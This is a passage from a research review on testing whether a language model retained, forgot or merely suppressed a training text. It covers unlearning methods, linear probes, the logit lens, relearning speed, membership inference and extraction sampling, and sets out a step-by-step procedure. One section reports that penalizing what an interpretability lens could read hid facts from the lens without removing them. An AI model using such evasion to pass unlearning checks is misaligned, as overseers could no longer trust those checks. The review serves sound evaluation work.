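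Detecting the facts with the logit lens was easier, because some of the layers it was applied to were ones Kaleem had kept unchanged. The probe's result at the last layer is more informative, because the signal had to remain detectable after passing through the layers trained with NPO. But the facts in these models were all suppressed in the same way, by retraining the upper layers, so a test that works on them could miss facts suppressed in other ways.

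### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem next applied the tests to models in which unlearning was free to change the lower layers too. Few of them met his three conditions. Gradient difference never did. NPO did so on two of three seeds in GPT-2 Small, and it met them on all three in Qwen3 only after he raised the perplexity limit to 35%. RMU succeeded only in Qwen3. The AUROC values below again compare each model with one that was never taught:

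| Test | NPO, GPT-2 Small | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that the facts look gone when tested with the probe but are still present when tested by relearning. The conflict is clear for RMU, where the probe is at chance and the relearning test separates the models well. For NPO in Qwen3, the two AUROC ranges overlap almost completely, and the evidence of a conflict comes from a second scale, on which the never-taught model's average is 0 and the taught model's is 1. On that scale, the NPO models scored 0.01 to 0.11 on the probe and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. Kaleem warns that the scale is unstable for relearning because the two models that define it sometimes barely differ. His evidence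 is therefore considerably stronger for RMU than for NPO.

He suggests that relearning is fast because the weights are still close to where they were when the model knew the facts, even if no linear trace remains in the activations. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) supports this with networks small enough for researchers to read directly. Erased knowledge came back when the networks were trained on unrelated material, and the weights moved back along almost exactly the path they had taken during erasure.

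A linear probe may also be too simple to detect the knowledge that remains. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer to generate full answers. When they asked a model that had undergone NPO what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, it answered 2004, but the decoder at a layer near the top produced the correct year, 2005. The decoders also recovered a good deal of content after unlearning with RMU, which had done well in earlier tests with linear probes.

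However, a trained decoder can learn things on its own. The researchers trained theirs on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest, but their main results don't include a decoder trained on a model that was never taught the facts. One of their benchmarks was TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, though it could not have known anything about them. The answers evidently share patterns that a model can learn, and a decoder could learn them too.

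### Answers less probable than in a model that never learned them

One sign of unlearning is an unusually low probability for the right answer, which can be measured without access to the model's interior. A model that never learned Marrand's birthplace would not be expected to give "Lisbon" an especially low probability. In GPT-2 Small, Kaleem's never-taught model gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. The suppressed models averaged −46 (about 1 in 10²⁰) and −28, and the NPO models averaged −33 and −36. In Qwen3, the right city's log-probability was 8 units below the never-taught level after RMU and 23 to 46 units below it after NPO. Every unlearned model had an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17 against the never-taught model.

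Part of this drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the right city's score by 10 to 17 units for the control people, whom no model had learned about. For the forgotten people, the score fell by a further 8 to 10 units in GPT-2 Small and 13 to 32 in Qwen3.

The formula for NPO helps to explain the overshoot. Kaleem set β to 0.1, and the taught model started out nearly certain of the right city. NPO has no rule for stopping at the never-taught level, and when the city's probability had fallen by a factor of 8,000, to about that level, the push to lower it still had 58% of its initial strength.

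Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, as independent support, but the figure he quotes is evidence against his claim. Yang and Yeung taught made-up facts to nine small models, unlearned them by several methods, and compared the results with models retrained without the facts. Some unlearned models closely matched the retrained ones on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, their loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 lower than the level expected if they had never learned them. Lower loss means the models gave the facts a higher probability, so they still had some of the knowledge.

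In the same study, however, gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the retrained model's, which agrees with Kaleem. The two results suggest that the direction of the error depends on the method and the wording. After unlearning, an answer can be much too improbable when the model is asked the targeted question and still too probable when it is asked a paraphrase.

Yang and Yeung took models that still had all the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers they were supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, this brought the answers close enough to the retrained model's level to pass every test based on outputs. An unusually low probability is therefore good evidence that the model was trained against an answer, but a normal probability does not rule it out.

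Kaleem's single-author study is small. It tests models with 124 million and 596 million parameters on one-token facts about 48 people. An earlier, unpublished version contained two programming errors, one of which reduced the taught GPT-2's accuracy on the forgotten people from 100% to 38%. Facts that take several tokens to state, or that appear in many contexts in the training data, may behave differently.

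### What fast relearning can show

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 published models produced by applying eight unlearning methods on TOFU. The study used a variant of the logit lens that first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the activations. It checked whether the forgotten author's name was among the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens, counting only questions where the model's output contained nothing about that author. In 85% of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model never trained on the authors. The typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original model and the one never trained on the authors.

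These scores predicted how the models would respond to relearning. Models with more internal access needed fewer steps to recover (correlation −0.70). They also tended to recover more, relative to a never-taught model given the same training (correlation 0.35), though this link was weaker among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting (0.18). The scores hardly predicted which facts would return, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 for individual questions, so we can infer little about Marrand from a result for a whole model.

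Some models did look like models that had never been taught the facts. The researchers checked the lens against the Unlearning Depth Score, which Lee, Kim and Jo introduced in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026). The score is based on transferring activations between models to test whether those activations still carry the forgotten answer. By that measure, certain versions of gradient difference and RMU had removed nearly everything, and relearning brought back at most 2.5% of the forgotten answers. Other versions of the same two methods scored poorly, and 70 to 80% of their forgotten answers came back. Whether a method suppresses facts or removes them seems to depend heavily on its settings.

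Developers cannot simply train a model to pass the test, however. When Song and colleagues penalized whatever the lens could read, the lens score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back rose from 28% to 39%. The penalty had made the facts harder for the lens to read without removing them.

Relearning tests need a comparison with material that was never taught, because a model can also learn new material quickly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on whole games but removed the training signal for every move made in reply to check. When they restored the signal late in training, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5% with the preparatory steps included. The models had already learned most of what they needed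 from the rest of the game. A scrambled version of the rule, equally hard for a new model, took them 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one.

The same happened with facts. The researchers withheld the training signal for the names of capital cities from 7-billion-parameter models, though the models could still read those names in the text. When they restored the signal at the last checkpoint, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the data a new model would have used. Compared only with a new model, they would seem to be recovering facts that they had never been taught.

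Past learning has a measurable effect when models that lost a skill are compared with models that never learned it. Chess models that had never learned to answer a check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as models that had learned and then lost the skill, even when both began at the same level. The two groups also differed after further training that left out all replies to check. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent put 81 to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies, while the never-taught models hardly changed. But in a test of English grammar, never-taught models needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as much data, so they were sometimes faster. In that test, unlearning had not reduced the skill to the never-taught level.

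*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned one language and then trained only on another, much like adopted children who stop hearing their first language. The models relearned the first language in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers. No one had trained these models to suppress their first language. Fast relearning is therefore evidence that a model once learned something, but it can follow either ordinary forgetting or suppression.

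### Why slow relearning does not prove absence

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made models that are slower to learn removed text later than models whose training data was only filtered. They trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They call this suppression during pretraining, although the model had not first learned those documents.

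They then trained each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counted how many tokens it needed to match a model trained on the unfiltered corpus at predicting such text. At the largest size, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the model with the added steps needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. At the smallest size, 113 million parameters, the ratio was about 3.

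The model with the added steps started out worse at medical questions, but that explains little of the difference. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining, it became slightly worse at those questions than the model with the added steps, yet it caught up after only 0.15 million tokens. They do not know why opposing a subject throughout pretraining has such a lasting effect.

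Relearning speed probably reflects how far the weights must move, which depends on what training discouraged as well as on what it left out. If slow relearning measured absence, the model with the added steps would have to lack medical knowledge more thoroughly than one that had simply never trained on the removed text, which is less likely. In the smallest models, the added steps increased the amount of relearning needed even when the medical documents stayed in the corpus, so a model can be slow to relearn a text that was in its training data.

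The experiment used one subject and one pretraining seed per model. Every model eventually caught up. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the largest model had trained on.

Damage to the model can also slow relearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive unlearning requests on Yi-6B. With a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, and training on that set again raised it to 80.8%. This exceeds the original score, so some of the recovery was probably new learning. With a learning rate ten times higher, accuracy fell to zero and recovered to only 2.1%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell to zero and recovered to only 1.8%, so the model had lost far more than the text it was meant to forget.

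In one setting, Xu, Yue and colleagues came closer to targeted and lasting removal. They updated only the most influential weights, which lowered accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and later training on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. They call the result "seemingly irreversible", but accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, and retraining on unrelated text is a weaker test of lasting removal than retraining on the forget set itself.

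They also found that how far the activations had moved from their original positions predicted whether a model would recover. Kaleem's models show that this distance alone cannot establish removal. He tried a rule that counted a change as specific to the forgotten people if their activations had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those of the controls. In GPT-2 Small, a method that provably removes all linear information about the city failed this test. In Qwen3, a suppressed model passed it even though 27 of its 28 layers had not changed.

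## How to measure whether a text formed a stable representation

The most direct way to test whether a model retained a text is to train some models with the text and others without it, then compare how well they predict it. This takes a lot of compute, so researchers more often use tests that need less, which can give false negatives or false positives. Neither a model's answers nor the distance its weights moved is enough to establish whether it retained the text.

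### Training with and without the text

Zhang and colleagues call the result of this comparison counterfactual memorization. Feldman and Zhang had tested a version of it on image models in 2020. The formula is:

mem(*x*) = average of *M*(*x*) over models trained with *x* − average of *M*(*x*) over models trained without *x*

Here *x* is a text and *M*(*x*) is the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly. The averages are over random subsets of the data and the randomness of training. If models trained with the Marrand page predict 60% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 45%, the page scores 0.15.

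Training new models for every document would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2 million documents. For any one document, roughly 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not, so the same 400 models yielded a score for every document. They needed this many because chance differences between training runs are far larger than the effect of a single document. Document rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely only once each group had about 96 models.

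Among the news articles, oddly formatted text scored highest. A 1937 report printed in capital letters scored 0.65, while an automated article about stock options, one of many with nearly the same wording, scored 0.04. Even after 60 passes over the data, 85% of the articles had never scored above 0.2.

A low score can mean either that models know the content well or that they learned it poorly. Among about 38,000 articles with near-copies, those with more near-copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), because models that missed one copy had usually trained on another. The hardest documents, many of them garbled or in foreign languages, also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. Looking at the two averages as well as their difference helps distinguish these cases. If both averages are high, the content is available elsewhere in the data, and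 if both are low, the text is probably weakly represented.

The score also doesn't capture any improvement that leaves the model's most likely token unchanged. If training raises the probability of "Lisbon" from 1% to 10% but "Vienna" is still more likely, the accuracy on that token stays at zero. *TRAP* (2026) gives a log-probability version of the formula that would register the change. It also shows that a single pair of models gives an unbiased estimate if each text has an even chance of inclusion. The errors would cancel out over many pairs, but the estimate for one text from one pair can still be far off.

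Zhang and colleagues used the same models to measure *counterfactual influence*, the effect of training on *x* on how well models predict a different text, *x′*. For the Marrand page, *x′* could be a plain question about her birthplace and its answer, which would test for more than memory of the page's wording. The strongest influence they found was between nearly identical articles. Articles that reported the same event in somewhat different words had less influence on one another, although the researchers suspect that this influence would be greater in larger models.

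### One passage in 32 training runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage by making training repeatable. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters, using eight seeds and four versions of the data per seed. The four models that shared a seed were identical to the last bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch for three of the four models. The new row contained a 194-token passage about an invented person, a similar passage about a real person, or random characters. The fourth model kept the original row.

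Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the other one did. The difference was about 0.04 nats per token for both passages and appeared with all eight seeds. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A loss lower by 0.04 nats means the correct token was about 4% more probable on average.) By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

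The strength of this null result as evidence depends on the smallest effect the experiment would have detected 80% of the time. For the passage about the invented person, that was 0.025 nats, so the experiment would probably have detected the original effect of 0.039 nats if it had lasted, but probably not an effect a quarter of that size. For the passage about the real person, the threshold was 0.079 nats, which is larger than the original effect, so the final result provides very little evidence about whether that effect faded.

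The choice of comparison mattered too. At the end of training, models with an inserted passage differed from the untouched models by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen. Any change to the data slightly alters the course of training, and the resulting drift can be mistaken for memory. Speck and Shepard avoided this by comparing models that had each received a passage.

They also measured how far the weights moved. Changing one row moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the random seed did, and a row of random characters moved them about as far as a row of prose. A large change in the weights is therefore not evidence that a model retained what the row contained.

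### Inserting many texts by coin flip

Randomized insertion lets researchers test thousands of texts in one training run. Hubble used it to study the effect of the number of copies, and Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used it to measure the effect of a single exposure. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers had published both the starting checkpoint and the order of the data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then compared the resulting model with the one from the developers' own run, which used the same data except where the documents were inserted.

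For each document, Banaei and colleagues calculated how much better their model predicted it than the original model did. They then subtracted the partner's gain from the inserted document's gain:

effect = (gain of the inserted document) − (gain of its partner)

For 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, the average effect was 0.022 nats per token. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

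Scientific papers that the researchers had not inserted still gained 0.042 nats on average, because most of the inserted text was other scientific papers. Inserting a particular paper had an effect of only 0.023 nats. Without these matched papers for comparison, most of the gain that looked like memory of a document would have come from familiarity with the genre.

Tests on the finished model alone would also have missed the forgetting. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps had an effect of 0.084 nats at the next checkpoint, and 21% of that remained at the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.022 nats, but 82% remained. The final effect was therefore about 0.018 nats in both cases. The learning rate fell steadily during this stage, so this is the trade-off between initial effect and retention that Lesci and colleagues described for Pythia.

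These are averages over documents, and the effect varied widely from one document to another. A randomized experiment can show that a model retains something from one exposure to a typical page without showing that it retained the Marrand page.

### Estimating influence from one finished model

Influence functions use gradients to estimate, without retraining, how a model's output would change if a given document had counted for slightly more or less in training. Ruis and colleagues used this kind of estimate to find the documents that influenced a model's answers to factual and mathematical questions.

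However, the estimates can be wrong. Speck and Shepard cite a 2022 study by Bae and colleagues, which found that influence functions do not closely approximate retraining without the example. An estimate made on the finished model also can't reveal an effect that has already faded. A low estimate for the Marrand page may mean only that other pages also give her birthplace.

### Guessing whether a text was in the data

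Membership inference scores can show how strong a trace a text left in a model, even when we already know from records that the model trained on it. The usual summary is the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate training texts from unseen ones.

Wei and colleagues tested four methods on Hubble. The results below are for the simplest one, which treats a lower loss as a sign of membership, applied to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

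| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy, even the best of the four methods reached only 0.55 to 0.58.

Stronger methods use reference models to correct for how easy each text is to predict. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to about 1 billion parameters, on random halves of the data. For each text, it compared the target model's loss with the losses of models that had trained on the text and those that had not. With 128 reference models and one pass over the usual amount of data, the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7 at every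 model size. For many texts, the verdict on whether the target model had trained on them was close to chance and could change with the random seed. Texts from late in training were easier to identify.

This works better the closer the reference model is to the target. Banaei and colleagues, whose reference model was nearly identical to the target, reached an AUROC of 0.77 for documents seen once. But at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unseen documents, they detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one document in 500 had been in the data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. For scientific papers, detection at that threshold rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, although each of the higher figures is based on only about 100 pairs.

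*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that earlier work had overstated the success of the method Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used, and that its scores are more useful for ranking examples than for deciding whether any one of them was in the training data. A result of "not in the data" is therefore weak evidence that a text left no trace in the model.

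### One completion or a thousand

Most extraction studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and count a text as extracted if the single resulting continuation matches it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss text a model is able to reproduce. In one example, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, but ranked the next correct token second, so greedy decoding picked a wrong token and did not return to the original text. When tokens were instead picked at random according to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

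If a continuation has probability *p* on each attempt, then:

chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A continuation with a probability of 0.001 fails the greedy test if a wrong token is more probable than the correct one at any step. In 1,000 sampled attempts, though, it appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The greedy test can also overstate how readily a model produces a passage. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 87%, the passage passes the test, but normal sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

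Calculating *p* takes only one pass through the model, as in Cooper and colleagues' test of books. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 emails from Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while repeated sampling could extract 9.0%.

With enough attempts, a model could produce a text by luck, so a text's extraction probability means little without a baseline. The researchers ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. They found that 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3% of the others.

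Extraction still misses most traces of training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership test most strongly identified as training data, of which 713 really were. The easiest of these to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being generated on each attempt, so someone would need roughly 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it. Training on these texts had left a detectable trace, but the model could not realistically recite any of them.

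### Measures that contradict one another

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same training run. In July 2025, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compared three definitions of when a model has memorized a string:

- *Recollection*: its loss on the string falls below a fixed threshold.
- *Counterfactual memorization*: its loss is lower than that of a model at the same stage of training that never trained on the string.
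- *Contextual memorization*: its loss is lower than the lowest that such a model reaches at any stage.

They trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language whose grammar let them control how common each string was. By the recollection measure, the model memorized the most common of three strings after 6 passes over the data, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The other two measures reversed the order. A common string shares more of its patterns with the rest of the data, so a model can predict it fairly well without training on it, and must predict it even better before those measures count it as memorized. The exact order depended on the language, and at least one other language was an exception to this pattern.

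The measures also gave different estimates of how much the model had memorized. When the model was best at predicting new strings in a highly varied language, it had memorized no strings according to the recollection measure and nearly all of them according to the other two. Adding training data increased memorization according to the recollection measure but reduced it according to the others.

The measures contradict each other because they test different things. Someone worried about a leaked password mainly needs to know whether the model can reproduce it, and the recollection measure comes closest to testing that. A stable representation has to result from a text's inclusion in training, so the counterfactual measure fits it best. The contextual measure is even stricter, since it discounts anything the model could eventually have learned from other text. A claim that a model "memorized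 5% of its data" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of memorization was used.

### A procedure for one text

To find out what happened to one text, such as the Marrand page, an investigator with access to the training data and the model could proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that training used the text, if possible from the record of batches, and search the corpus for copies, rewordings and translations. Any of these could produce an effect that seems to come from the page.
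2. Compare the model's loss on the text with its loss on unseen text of the same kind, length and difficulty. For a single fact, compare the probability of "Lisbon" after Marrand's name with its probability after the names of invented clockmakers, since Lisbon may simply be a likely city.
3. Repeat the comparison at several checkpoints, starting just before the exposure. An effect of the text should be absent at first and appear soon after the model trains on it. Later checkpoints show how much of it lasts.
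4. Repeat it with reworded versions of the text and in training runs with other seeds. If retraining is affordable, leave the text out of half the runs, which makes the comparison counterfactual.
5. Give the model the original text up to the answer, then ask plain questions. Use the same number of prompts and the same pass mark for both, and sample many answers or calculate the probability of the right one.
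6. If the weights are available, apply linear probes, the logit lens and relearning, and compare the results with those of several models that never learned the fact.

A single never-taught model is a poor baseline for some of these measurements. In Kaleem's larger model, never-taught versions that differed only in seed assigned different probabilities to the right answers, with AUROC values as far from 0.5 as 0.37 and 0.63.

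Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model. They can use a smaller one as a substitute, but Gu and colleagues showed that a small model may learn nothing from text that a larger one learns well.

### What each state should look like

The table shows the results to expect from these tests if the page was omitted, weakly represented, stored but hard to recall, or suppressed, assuming no other page gives Marrand's birthplace. A question mark means that the result could easily fit another state.

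| Test | Omitted | Weakly represented | Stored but hard to recall | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the original wording, compared with unseen text | Same (?) | Same or slightly lower (?) | Clearly lower | Normal or unusually high (?) |
| Results across checkpoints | No change specific to the page | A small gain that fades | A gain that largely lasts | A gain that lasts until the later training, then a sharp drop |
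| Prompt with the original context | Fails (?) | Usually fails (?) | Succeeds | Usually fails (?) |
| Plain questions | Fail (?) | Fail (?) | Fail or succeed only sometimes (?) | Fail (?) |
| Reasoning or a first-token hint | Helps only with guessing (?) | May help a little (?) | Often helps | Depends on the later training (?) |
| Internal tests, compared with never-taught models | Same (?) | Same or slightly stronger (?) | Stronger | Often stronger, but the tests may disagree (?) |
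| Repeated training | Same failure every time (?) | Result varies between runs | Trace recurs | Trace and drop both recur if both stages are repeated |

Every cell in the row for plain questions, the test most people try first, has a question mark. The row for checkpoints is the most informative because checkpoints let us track the effect from the exposure onward. A model that could answer plain questions before post-training but cannot afterward has either forgotten the fact or learned not to give it. If the right answer is now much less probable than in models that were never taught the fact, suppression is the better explanation.

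Ordinary post-training is a poor default explanation for a missing text. When Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the standard steps that turn OLMo 2 into an assistant, 89% of the average effect of one exposure remained. Unlike unlearning, these steps did not target the inserted documents.

Omission and a very weak trace are the hardest to tell apart without training records. As the effect of a text approaches zero, the two columns become the same, and only a larger sample allows a test to distinguish a weaker trace from omission.

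### How many passages a test needs

Suppose an investigator compares the loss on passages that a model trained on with the loss on unseen passages. The size of the sample depends on *d*, the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the losses, which measures how much they vary from passage to passage. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≈ 16 ÷ *d*² passages in each group

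If training lowers the average loss by 0.1 nats and the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect size *d* is 0.2 and the investigator needs about 400 passages in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number to 1,600. With a *d* of 0.5, 64 passages per group are enough.

Reducing the variation in scores can help far more than adding passages. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, raw log-probabilities separated inserted documents from their partners with an AUROC of only 0.519. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.07, and detecting it would take roughly 3,500 documents in each group. Subtracting the twin model's log-probabilities and comparing documents in matched pairs reduced this to 13 pairs for 80% power in a one-sided test. Replacing the twin with a model retrained from a different seed required 14 pairs, and replacing it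 with the public checkpoint from before the 50-billion-token stage, which is much easier to obtain, required 87.

These numbers apply to collections of passages. An investigator who cares only about the Marrand page has one passage, and asking 400 questions about it does not provide 400 independent samples. The sample has to consist of training runs instead, some with the page and some without. With eight runs in each group, a test would reliably detect only an effect of at least about 1.4 between-run standard deviations, so a direct test of one obscure page is often inconclusive.

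### What an outsider can establish

Outsiders usually can't get the corpus, checkpoints or weights of a closed model. Some services report token log-probabilities, while others return only text. Text alone is sometimes enough to show that a passage or a close copy was in the training data, if the model completes a long and distinctive stretch of it word for word.

With log-probabilities, the owner of a large collection can also test whether the model was trained on the collection as a whole. A newspaper, for example, could compare its published articles with unpublished ones by the same writers from the same period. The match has to be close, because a model trained on many similar articles will also predict unseen ones better. Using more articles does not remove the bias from a poor match. The newspaper would also probably lack a good reference model, so it might need thousands of articles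 rather than the dozen or so that were enough for Banaei and colleagues.

An outsider cannot tell from a wrong answer why the model gave it. If the model repeatedly answers "Lisbon" when given the original context or allowed to reason, the fact is probably stored but hard to recall, provided that the model doesn't produce unseen facts of the same kind just as often. If no prompt produces "Lisbon", all the other explanations are still possible.

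Failing to find an effect limits how large it could be but does not show that it is zero. If "Lisbon" never appears in 1,000 sampled answers, its probability in each answer could still be as high as 0.3%, because a word with that probability would be absent from all 1,000 about 5% of the time. This limit applies only to the prompt tested. A report that a model did not retain a text should therefore state the smallest effect the test could have detected.
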